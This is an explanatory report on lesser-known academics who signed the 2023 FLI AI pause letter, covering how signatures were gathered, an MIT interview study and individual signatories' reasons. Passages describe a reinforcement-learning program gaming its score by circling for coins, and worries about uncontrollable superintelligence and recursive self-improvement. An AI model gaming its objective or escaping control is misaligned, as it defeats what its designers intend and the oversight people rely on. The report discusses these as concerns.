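# Less prominent academic signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter and their reasons

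## The pause letter and the academics who signed it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, calls for a halt of at least six months in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to write text from very large amounts of existing text. The American company OpenAI had announced it about a week before the letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on the large-scale risks of new technologies since 2014, wrote the letter and collected its signatures.

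The public came to know the letter by a few famous names. When the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk two months later, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), published in *Fortune*, identified the earlier letter by mentioning Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other "tech luminaries". Three of the famous signatories were academics: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of FLI. Most of the other early signatories were professors and university researchers little known outside their fields. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT interview study, observed that they had received almost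 no attention and that commentators had lumped them together as supporters of the letter.

### What the letter asked for

FLI wanted a "public and verifiable" pause that included every key developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

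The request was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale, and its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that only a very small number of developers could train such models. The request was also vague in places. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though FLI's staff later proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause might apply above some threshold. *Wired* pointed out in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* that FLI also proposed no way to check that a company had stopped.

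Besides the pause, FLI called for a programme that would take years to carry out. It wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, an auditing system, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It also wanted researchers to turn from building larger models to making existing ones safer. Signatories often return to two of the qualities it listed, interpretability and alignment. An *interpretable* model is one whose outputs people can explain from its internal workings. An *aligned* model pursues what its designers or users intend.

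FLI put the dangers as four questions. Should we let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? Only the last two necessarily concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's prospects. The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the letter. A signature alone is hard to interpret, mainly because a professor worried about election propaganda and a professor worried about human extinction could both find their concern in the same paragraph.

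No pause followed. When FLI released another letter in 2025, Futurism judged that the 2023 one had done pretty much nothing, and noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5 that summer.

### How FLI gathered the signatures

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, including Bengio and Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and, according to the institute, learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign it.

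FLI sought signatures privately at first, then publicly. Struckman and Kupiec report that it had signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. This was probably no more than two weeks, because the letter's request depends on GPT-4, which was just two weeks old when the letter became public on Tuesday 28 March. The letter itself is dated 22 March. The wording also changed late. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quotes a version of the central demand with a parenthesis saying that GPT-5 was then being trained. OpenAI denied this, and the final text omits the parenthesis. Some of the earliest signatories may therefore have read a slightly different letter.

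The second stage was a form on FLI's website that anyone could fill in. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the press embargo ended, and pranksters found the form and added false names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists OpenAI head Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun among the false signatories. Brandon Gorrell, writing for the news site Pirate Wires, also found the names of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told him that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then appeared again.

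FLI responded by no longer displaying new names, though it kept collecting them. In a notice above the list, which then had just over 1,100 names, it cited high demand and said it had directly verified the signatures near the top. For a signature now marked "verified", FLI has either been in contact with the person or found a public declaration of signing. Every other published name has passed an email check and filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff member has looked at it. These checks are reasonable protection against a fake Xi Jinping signature but weaker protection against someone entering the name of a real but obscure professor, though few people would seem to have a reason to do that.

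The halt also helps to explain why the published totals differ so much. On 31 March Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that over 30,000 people had signed. On the same day Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave the figure as more than 1,800. Both can be right if FLI was counting the forms it had received and Reuters was counting the names on display. A similar difference probably explains the two totals that later writers quote. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 signatures in under two months, while the counter on FLI's page stands at 31,810. The larger number most likely includes submissions that FLI later discarded or never published. If so, more than a third failed the checks or were duplicates, which is a high share but plausible for an open form. Neither FLI nor Struckman and Kupiec explain the gap, so this is an inference.

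Professors made up a small part of either total. FLI counted over 1,500 in the first days, roughly one signatory in twenty. They were prominent because their names appeared near the top of the list.

### The academics on the early list

Here, an academic signatory is anyone who gave a university or public research post as their affiliation, including retired professors. Two copies of the signature list from the letter's first days preserve the order in which FLI displayed these signatories. One is a blog repost titled *List of Signatories in the Letter*; the other was sent to a Google Groups mailing list under the letter's own title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They agree on the names relevant to this report. Both evidently come from the same web page, so their agreement is evidence only that the names were copied accurately.

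Many of the first 76 signatories are celebrities, company heads or FLI staff. A long run of academics follows. The *list sample* consists of the 68 academics at positions 77 to 150, excluding six people there from companies and other organisations. They divide as follows by the field indicated in each person's entry.

| Field | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and robotics | 24 | Michael Wellman (Michigan), Hector Geffner (RWTH Aachen), Jean-Claude Latombe (Stanford) |
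| Physics and astronomy | 6 | Berndt Mueller (Duke) |
| Mathematics and statistics | 3 | Olle Häggström (Chalmers) |
| Life sciences, including biomedical engineering | 3 | Michael Gillings (Macquarie) |
| Philosophy and ethics | 2 | Peter Reiner (British Columbia) |
| Safety engineering | 1 | Václav Nevrlý (Ostrava) |
| No field given | 29 | Arturo Giraldez (University of the Pacific), Andrew Barto (Massachusetts Amherst) |

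The last row covers people whose field is unclear from their entries, many of whom gave only "Professor" and a university. Giraldez is a historian, but his entry doesn't show it. Barto's doesn't show his field either, though Struckman and Kupiec describe him as best known for foundational work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The count of 24 people in computing is therefore a minimum. They make up 35 per cent of the whole sample and 62 per cent of the 39 people whose field is clear, and the true share probably lies between those figures. Some classifications were also judgement calls. Geffner and two others count as computing people because of their memberships in AI and computing societies, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, could equally be counted among the philosophers.

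The academic signatories came from a wide range of fields. Wellman chaired computer science and engineering at Michigan, and Latombe is a roboticist, by then retired. Mueller is a physicist, and Reiner works on neuroethics, the ethics of brain science and of technologies that act on the mind. Professors of law, linguistics and medicine appear further down the list. There are more physicists than one might expect for a letter about language models. Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI are both physics professors, so some of the physicists may have signed through FLI's contacts.

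There are other signs that colleagues passed the letter to each other. Four of the 68 work at the University of Michigan, all in computing. Five people from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg appear at various points on the longer list, four of them physicists or mathematicians by title. Such clusters could also arise by chance in a list this long.

The 67 people in the sample who named an institution work in 21 countries. Twenty-three are in the United States, seven each in Britain and Australia, and four in Belgium. The other 17 countries, which include Norway and the Philippines, have between one and three each. Nobody in the sample named a Chinese university, although researchers at Wuhan and Tsinghua appear later.

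They were also senior. Fourteen were emeritus or retired, nine were associate professors and only five were assistant professors; nearly all the others held full chairs or ran research centres. But this sample comes from near the top of the list, which seems to put senior titles first rather than follow the order of signing, so it can't show whether the letter appealed mainly to older, established academics. University staff fill most of the places up to about 220, founders and chief executives then mix in, software engineers become common after 550, and most of the doctoral students come later still. The ordering affects the figures for fields and countries less, but the 68 people are under five per cent of the professors FLI counted and are not a random sample.

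"Less prominent" here refers to newspaper coverage. Among computer scientists, it would be a poor description of Barto or of Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, whose entry lists a major award for research excellence in AI.

### From a name to a reason

An entry on the list usually gives the signatory's name and workplace and, in rather more than half the sample, their field. No entry gives a reason for signing. The MIT students spoke to at least four of the 68 (Barto, Reiner, Winfield and Benjamin Kuipers of Michigan), which separately confirms that those four signed.

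When signatories did not explain why they signed, neither the letter nor their field is a safe guide to their reasons. The Future of Life Institute warns that its answers to common questions about the letter do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, and concedes that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". A roboticist might have signed out of fear for jobs, because the machines are unpredictable, or because a respected colleague sent the link.

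Absence from the list is just as ambiguous, because someone could withdraw and still share many signatories' concern about the speed of AI development. Ken Holstein, an assistant professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, signed early and appears at number 349 in the *List of Signatories in the Letter*, but a day later he asked FLI to remove his name. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reports that he did so as scientists began to debate what to demand at that moment, and places him among people uneasy about the letter's focus on long-term risks when existing systems already posed threats. He still worried about speed, telling *Wired* that he found recent developments very exciting but that AI was "very much in a 'move fast and break things' phase", perhaps moving too fast for regulators to keep up.

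## What interviews with early signatories found

In the spring of 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, 100 of them to the first signatories with public email addresses. The rest went to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because the students expected emails from their own MIT addresses to reach those inboxes. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered two questionnaires to anyone who didn't have time.

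Thirty-seven people contributed, about a quarter of those contacted, and the students spoke with 21 of them. The interviewees came from five continents. Most of the people quoted by name are academics, from doctoral students to retired professors, but they also include company heads and software developers. The reference list places the conversations between 20 April and 8 May, about a month after the letter became public. It also gives one earlier date, 23 March, presumably by mistake, since the letter was not yet public.

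### Signing without expecting a pause

Almost none of the signatories the students interviewed had much hope, when they signed, that the laboratories would stop for six months. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, did not believe that any signatory had really expected a pause. More than a few respondents doubted that a pause was even the right step, though some liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit".

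Some signatories' disagreements went well beyond feasibility. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said you weigh up such a document, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". The students took this to be the consensus.

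Vardi signed the letter even though he disagreed with almost every line. He saw it as the first public statement by many technology leaders, some of them from industry, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates saw potential for public impact because of who the main signatories were. Both men cared more about making a public warning than about its wording, which is a coherent reason to sign even for someone who rejects the letter's central demand.

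The students' other main finding is that a large majority of the signatories did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in some parts of the letter. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they give no count and the quoted words come from one anonymous respondent. Their questionnaires asked people to rate statements from 1 to 5, but none of the statements mentioned extinction. The closest ones were about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like ability across most kinds of task, was likely within a lifetime, and whether unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use. The students base their argument on quotations rather than the ratings, so "a large majority" is their interpretation of what people told them.

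Respondents who did not envisage an apocalypse could also hold different beliefs about it. Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us", but he declined to say whether it was coming and wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger" first. A few respondents shared the letter's focus on existential risk. James Koppel, a software researcher with an MIT doctorate, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, works on the risk from superintelligence, so the letter's longer-term questions were part of his own research.

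### Developers, regulators and the public

Every signatory who replied agreed that AI was developing too fast. They hoped a public statement would encourage caution among regulators, the public and the companies building large models, though few had equal faith in all three.

Reiner hoped to influence the developers. He thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". His reasoning depends on a view of competition that Benjamin Kuipers, the Michigan computer scientist, described to the students. Each company fears that the winner will take the whole market, so a company that slows down alone loses ground, and none of them trusts the others to slow down too. Kuipers did not think the companies wanted to destroy the world, but he thought a pause improbable, partly because of this mistrust. A public call from hundreds of researchers might at least help a cautious manager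 justify slowing down. Struckman and Kupiec call the competitive pressure "Moloch", after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, although Tegmark was the only signatory to use the name.

Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down, while admitting that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise. Perilli thought it was naive to hope they would slow down. He said that people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

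Alan Winfield, the robot ethicist in Bristol, had regulators in mind. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he told the students. "Regulators will." Alessandro Saffiotti, who heads a robotics laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, hoped to alert politicians and the public to the uncontrolled development and use of language models. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School in Britain, was less hopeful and said that governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer vision researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, was encouraged by how quickly the American government was moving but said it would "probably mess it up".

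The signatories interviewed wanted quite different rules. Winfield pointed to aviation, where he thought regulation had produced both safety and innovation because shared standards give engineers a framework. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry but no restriction on research, and called this "kind of a quandary". Isola would have been more comfortable with development only in a research setting, though he conceded that the two are hard to separate. Rosman suggested oversight committees, less public access to the largest models and perhaps a limit on model size in certain domains. Vardi and Isola both mentioned, with varying certainty, controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. The students found no consensus beyond the need for some significant regulation.

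The most widely shared hope was to reach the public. According to the students, every interviewee signed with some hope of improving how people understood AI. Chuck Anderson, a machine learning researcher at Colorado State University, blamed poorly reviewed publications and the popular press for a misunderstanding of what AI could do and for too little thought about harm. This aim also helps to explain why people signed a text they disliked, since a letter can start a public argument even if its demands are the wrong ones to guide a regulator.

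### Objectives and engineering

Barto's worry came from his own field, reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes an objective function, a rule that scores what the program does, and the program searches for behaviour that earns the highest score. The designer doesn't know beforehand what that behaviour will be. Barto said the danger is that "you ask for something, but not what you should have asked for". Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a racing game in which a program told to maximise its score drives in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, instead of progressing along the course. Barto referred the students to the last section of his textbook and to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

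Barto's conclusions in the interview were more immediate than those of arguments for existential risk, which often start from the same point but assume a much more powerful system. He wanted more work on explainable AI, and he contrasted the present with his early career, when it was exciting if a system did something unexpected because "we did things in the lab, and it wasn't a product". Saffiotti similarly argued that people were building systems too complex to understand or control and might still use them in ways that directly affect human lives.

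Winfield called the practice "just bad engineering". He said that careful engineering takes time and that nobody would accept "move fast and break things" as a motto for the railways. Barto similarly said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge does not simply build one and let the public try it. This argument applies to any product that a company releases before understanding how it behaves, so it does not depend on any view about superhuman machines.

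Isola described how software companies defend their current release practices. Consequences are hard to anticipate, and releasing a product can be the fastest way to find and solve its problems, so many people think that regulation has to wait for the first catastrophe. Rosman replied that releasing and revising works only while mistakes are recoverable. With AI he saw "a potential branch of the future where you only have one shot". Present and existential concerns are hard to separate here, because Rosman criticised current release practices partly for the harm a later mistake might cause.

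Petersen attributed the problem to training and temperament. He described a "Peter Parker phenomenon", named after Spider-Man, in which people who work very hard to gain power think less about what to do with it. As a remedy, he suggested that technical universities such as MIT require some philosophy.

Barto has since repeated these concerns. In March 2025 he and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on reinforcement learning, as Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reported. They used the occasion to criticise AI companies, comparing them to builders who test a bridge by opening it to the public, according to TechSpot's *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize unsafe state AI*. Barto had told the students almost exactly the same thing two years earlier. According to heise online's *Turing Award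 winners warn against current AI developments*, the warning was about insufficient testing and too much interest in profit, not doomsday or a "killer AGI". This doesn't prove what Barto was thinking when he signed, but he made the same complaint when he wasn't explaining his signature, so it was probably more than a justification he came up with afterwards.

He has been less definite about alignment. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Brodsky's interview with him for IBM, he called it "a non-trivial problem" and said he had no prescription for it. He hoped that reinforcement learning could help systems adopt their users' values, and he stressed specifying rewards carefully so that a system does not come up with something unexpected and possibly harmful. He was also interested in giving a system several reward signals instead of one, as different parts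 of the brain may receive different signals. He saw no use in making human-level intelligence a goal.

Barto has not turned against the technology. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026) reports that he told the conference by video link in June 2026 that reinforcement learning would be central to truly autonomous, self-improving AI. Liu's short account of the talk includes no warning about such systems. Barto had already told the students that he did not want regulation to hold back research, so the talk is less of a reversal than it may seem.

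### Misuse, work and power

Rosman was the most specific about misuse. He said a fraudster could clone someone's voice from a short recording and make a false kidnapping claim far more convincing. He also cited an experiment in which researchers used language models to synthesise ibuprofen, and reasoned that others could apply the method to toxic substances. Vardi expected phishing emails to increase in number and quality while few people knew how to recognise them.

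Isola worried most about weapons. He thought it nearly certain that many countries would adapt these models for war. The country with the most powerful AI would gain an advantage, and the others would have to keep up, which "creates an arms race". He had supported open-source technology all his life but now found it "deeply uncomfortable" to consider whether developers should release such models openly.

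Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Reiner expected the largest transformation of work in human history, with new kinds of job appearing as others vanished. Rosman did not think society could retrain people fast enough. He also worried that a large group of people without work would have no stake in their society's success, and that this could destabilise large economies and potentially lead to violence. Reiner also wondered what would be left for the average person to do after handing over more and more complex mental tasks to machines.

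Reiner said that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states, and were already more powerful than most of the smaller ones. He thought the companies knew this while the public was "walking blindly" into it. Winfield objected that large companies were making vast sums from publicly funded science. He was also angry about the treatment of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms, often in poorer countries, for low pay and without psychological support. He was one of very few respondents to mention AI's environmental impact.

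Several others feared a loss of trust. Kuipers argued that people rely on products and services to meet certain expectations, and that undermining this confidence enough could do "a huge amount of damage to society". Barto said that readers tend to believe respectable journalists partly because such journalists will retract their errors, and that he did not know how to build anything equivalent into a chatbot.

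Every respondent was hopeful about some part of AI, even while wanting to slow it down. Isola was excited about biology and drug discovery, Petersen could imagine cures for cancer, and Kuipers regarded AI as a science for understanding the mind.

### How much the interviews can show

The study was coursework for an MIT class and was not peer reviewed, as Struckman and Kupiec state at the start. They also admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, which could skew the results in either direction. Signatories with reservations about the letter had more reason to give an interview than those who agreed with it, which would exaggerate the amount of dissent. But those with strong fears of extinction may have welcomed another chance to warn about it. The extra emails to MIT signatories also gave MIT more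 weight than it had on the list.

Timing is a more serious problem for the finding about the pause. By late April the laboratories had not paused, and critics had attacked the letter for weeks. Respondents could say more easily then that they had never expected a pause than they could have on the day they signed, and some may have misremembered their hopes.

The sample also includes people outside academia. Perilli is one of the people the students quote most often, including on whether anyone expected a pause, and they do not separate academics' answers from those of people in industry. The students state that one interviewee, Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft executive who taught at MIT's business school, had not signed the letter. They include his comments on facial recognition, data labelling and the culture of the technology industry among the signatories' worries, but leaving them out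 would not change the main findings.

The interviewees read and approved how the students represented them, so a reader can be fairly confident that Winfield and Barto stand by the reasons attributed to them. But interviewees could also remove anything embarrassing. Embarrassment may be why the signatory who admitted to not reading the whole letter was anonymous. The interviews are therefore strong evidence of the reasons particular academics gave, but weak evidence of how common any reason was among all the professors who signed.

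### The objection about present harms

Critics complained from the start that FLI had neglected the harm AI was already doing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face and co-author of a paper the letter cited, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, said the letter left out the growing dominance of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and companies' exaggerated claims about their products. She argued that focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the need for regulation and enforcement now.

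Others attacked the ideas behind the letter. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blamed longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, for promoting AGI as a saviour and then panicking at the speed of progress. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed with the letter that AI labs were in an out-of-control race but thought longtermists misunderstood how language models work.

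The objection is partly right about the letter's text. FLI asked about propaganda and jobs, but it said little about who was already being hurt, and its questions built up to the loss of control of civilisation. The objection is mostly wrong about the signatories whom the students interviewed. Reiner was worried about the power of a few companies, Anderson complained that the public misunderstood what AI could do, and Samuel Tenka, an MIT doctoral student, said that programs could already do much of the work of the "creative class". These concerns are close to Myers West's three points. Winfield's concern for content moderators went further into present harms than anything in the letter.

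But the critics also objected to the letter's consequences, and the signatories' private reasons don't answer that objection. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces a *Nature* editorial on the wider debate about AI and extinction, which describes two ways such talk can do damage. The image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. If that is correct, Vardi and Baeza-Yates contributed to the problem by lending their authority to a text they disagreed with. Newspaper readers in March saw their names under FLI's arguments and had no way of knowing that they had signed for different reasons.

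Vardi was in effect betting that public attention, once aroused, would turn to the "clear and present danger". The interviews record what signatories hoped for, so they cannot show whether readers or governments responded as he expected. They also barely cover racist and sexist bias, which Reuters gave as an example of the immediate harms that the critics had in mind. The students' list of worries includes emotional attachment to chatbots and the water that data centres consume, but it has no heading for discrimination.

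## What individual academics said about signing

A few professors publicly explained, under their own names, why they had signed, most within two weeks of the letter's release. They spoke before it was clear that no laboratory would pause, so their statements are better evidence of what signatories hoped for at the time than the later MIT interviews are.

### Dangers nobody had mapped

Pierre Baldi and Padhraic Smyth, professors of computer science at the University of California, Irvine, gave their reasons to Murray (2023), writing for the university shortly before 12 April. Baldi said he had signed on the first day. He thought models such as GPT-4 were rapidly approaching AGI, and pointed out that they could draw on humanity's collective knowledge in a way no single person can. He said people could put that knowledge to good use, but that it also carried dangers, some unforeseen. He called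 this "the main reason for seeking a moratorium".

Baldi accepted that the familiar worries about bias, misinformation, jobs, cyberattacks and weapons were legitimate. He also wanted people to think about unprecedented situations, such as many language models cooperating or competing with one another, or an AI investing better than any human or designing political systems for us. That spring he was teaching a new course in which students had to imagine as many good and harmful uses of language models as they could. He had first written about AI's challenge to what it means to be human more than twenty years earlier, in his book *The Shattered Self*.

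Baldi doubted that anyone could achieve a real worldwide pause, but thought the letter would be useful for raising awareness even if it failed. Many of the MIT interviewees agreed. Because Baldi expressed this view so early, hindsight probably doesn't explain it.

Andrew Sepielli raised the concern that a pause observed by only some developers could be worse than none, because careful developers would take the letter seriously and fall behind those who ignored it. He was commenting on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Baldi's point about awareness doesn't answer this objection. But no laboratory stopped, and the objection matters only if some do.

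Smyth told Murray that researchers know how to write down the mathematics and algorithms by which a model learns from data, but "don't have the tools" to characterise what it can do once it has learned. He added that models don't detect gaps in their own knowledge, so they produce confident, plausible text even when its facts are completely wrong. He wanted researchers to look harder at safety and to put the common good ahead of commercial interests.

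Smyth argued for testing before release by comparing AI models to cars, which have to pass safety tests, and to drugs, which have to go through clinical trials. This is a good argument for checking a model before the public can use it, but a weaker one for FLI's request that laboratories not train the next model at all, since a carmaker can build a prototype before testing it. Smyth's point about missing tools partly answers this objection, because if nobody can tell what a trained model can do, a test before release may miss the danger.

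Their colleague Sameer Singh, an associate professor who had spent five or six years studying how to interpret and analyse language models, shared much of this concern but did not sign. He told Murray that people were adopting the models faster than researchers could understand them, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. But he thought the letter didn't describe concrete dangers or offer plans that anyone could act on. He thought the real danger was that models are "misleadingly intelligent", meaning good enough for companies to deploy in critical applications but less reliable than they seem. He also worried about a few companies controlling the technology.

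Singh and Smyth, who worked in the same department, both complained that nobody understood the models well enough, and both saw danger in models that sound more reliable than they are. They differed over whether to sign the letter, which emphasised other dangers.

### Time to study one model before the next

Peter Stone, a computer scientist and director of robotics at the University of Texas at Austin, is number 39 on the letter's list of signatories. When he signed, he chaired the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a project on the technology's long-term implications. He told *Wired* (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*) that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers.

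Stone was troubled by the short interval between models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and upgraded it with GPT-4 the following March, which he said had barely given researchers and the public time to explore the first version's benefits and possible misuses. He wanted "a little bit of experience" of how people could use and misuse such systems before anyone raced to build the next one.

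His statement, made under his own name the day after the letter became public, lends some support to the MIT students' claim that most signatories did not envisage an apocalypse. But one person's statement doesn't show how many others agreed.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had spent the previous year working on alignment at OpenAI, reported a more mundane version of the same reason on his blog. A friend in academic AI, long sceptical of predictions of doom, had signed the letter. The friend and his colleagues had begun writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, but the release of GPT-4 a few months later made the work obsolete. They were now writing about GPT-4 and wondered whether GPT-5 would make those papers obsolete too. Aaronson remarked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough to get papers into AI conferences. The account is second-hand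 and the friend is anonymous, but it is one of the few explanations that account for the length of the proposed pause.

Aaronson was unconvinced by signatories who did not fear catastrophe. He argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity are consistent in calling for a halt, but he was confused by those who signed while still belittling GPT's abilities. He asked whether they would also have paused the printing press to prevent Europe's religious wars, or radio to prevent the rise of Hitler.

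Stone can reasonably reply that he was asking for a delay between one version and the next, which would have sacrificed far less than doing without the technology. Aaronson's examples also assume that somebody could have foreseen the particular harm, but Stone and Smyth argued that nobody yet knew what harm to expect and that researchers needed time to find out.

### Imposing a risk on other countries

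Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wrote on 29 March that he had signed the letter and strongly supported it. His comment is preserved in *FLI open letter* (2023), an online discussion among people who mostly took existential risk seriously already. Miller did too, but much of his argument was about consent. He wrote that Americans are 4 per cent of the world's population, and that their AI industry was exposing the other 96 per cent to existential risk without asking them.

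Miller disputed the common argument that AI developers must move fast because a worse actor, usually China, would otherwise catch up. He wrote that the United States had used this reasoning before, when it built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany and the hydrogen bomb because it feared the Soviet Union. In his view, neither rival was close. Americans, he wrote, had difficulty accepting that "we might be the baddies". He thought the American AI industry was probably years ahead in 2023 and was again exaggerating the threat.

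The atomic bomb fits this argument better than the hydrogen bomb. Germany was far from having a nuclear weapon, but the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, less than a year after the first American test. Miller had also taught online for a year for the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, and he wrote that students there would be appalled by American hubris, though he did not report that any of them had said so. He also claimed that American companies had a legal duty to put quarterly profits ahead of human survival. When another commenter challenged this, he conceded that he might be wrong and suggested saying only that companies tend to put short-term profits first.

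Paul Dourish, a professor of informatics at Irvine, also objected to a race, but attributed it to markets. He told Murray that market competition "actively incentivizes exactly the problems" FLI had described, and that society might need to think differently about ownership and regulation. One government can change the incentives for companies racing for customers at home, but safely slowing a race for power between countries probably requires an agreement between them.

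### Three researchers in AI safety

Roman Yampolskiy and David Krueger, academics who study the risk of losing control of AI, a fear behind the letter, both signed it, but no public explanation of either signature has been found. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, may not have signed.

Yampolskiy's entry, at number 91, lists him only as "Professor", with no field or university. He is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. The university's *Q&A* (2024) credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. It says he believes that people cannot control artificial *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that such a system would therefore be highly likely to do immense harm to its creators.

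This is a stronger claim than saying nobody has yet learned to control such a system. If control is an unsolved engineering problem, researchers can use a pause to work on it, and it would be safe to continue once they succeed. But if control is impossible, no amount of research will produce a method, so a pause can only postpone the danger unless governments use the time to agree never to build superintelligence.

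In the letter, the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Someone who thinks, as Yampolskiy does, that superintelligence is uncontrollable would expect no superintelligent system ever to meet this condition, so it amounts to a permanent ban on such systems. Most readers would assume that careful work could eventually meet it.

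None of this establishes why Yampolskiy signed. The university published its interview in July 2024, more than a year after the letter, and the interview is about superintelligence in general. His view could have led him to support the letter as a first step or to dismiss a six-month pause as pointless. He might also have signed to draw attention to the issue, which was the reason Baldi gave.

Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2023, is number 139 on the letter's list of signatories. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. By July 2026 he had founded a non-profit called Evitable. His move from a Cambridge post to running it suggests a lasting commitment, but doesn't show what he hoped the pause letter would achieve.

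Krueger's later comments are about a different appeal, a statement by employees of the leading laboratories that Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. They were particularly concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

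Asked about their motives, Krueger guessed that many had signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. He thought recursive self-improvement and misalignment were closely linked, and said it would be "insane" to pursue self-improvement and fully hand over the controls to a system that was not clearly aligned. Taken by itself, this remark allows that a system could be clearly aligned, which is a more hopeful position than Yampolskiy's. The employees' request also addressed how to verify a pause, which FLI's letter had not. Nolan found that the debate still included the fear of handing China an advantage, which Miller had tried to answer in 2023. Some experts were suggesting a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and mutual limits.

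Critch's signature is unconfirmed. His name is not among the 1,341 entries on the *List of Signatories in the Letter*, but this is weak evidence that he didn't sign. The list also omits Baldi and Miller, who both say they signed. This copy of the list dates from the letter's first days, and many more people signed later.

He opened *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) by complaining that nobody seemed able to remember his views on existential risk and OpenAI, because they did not match those of any one tribe. He set them out together so that readers would not assume that supporting one thing meant opposing another. In the subtitle, he asks for more empathy, more unification of concerns and "less vilification of OpenAI". These priorities are compatible with either supporting or opposing a pause.

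### Other signatories' fields and posts

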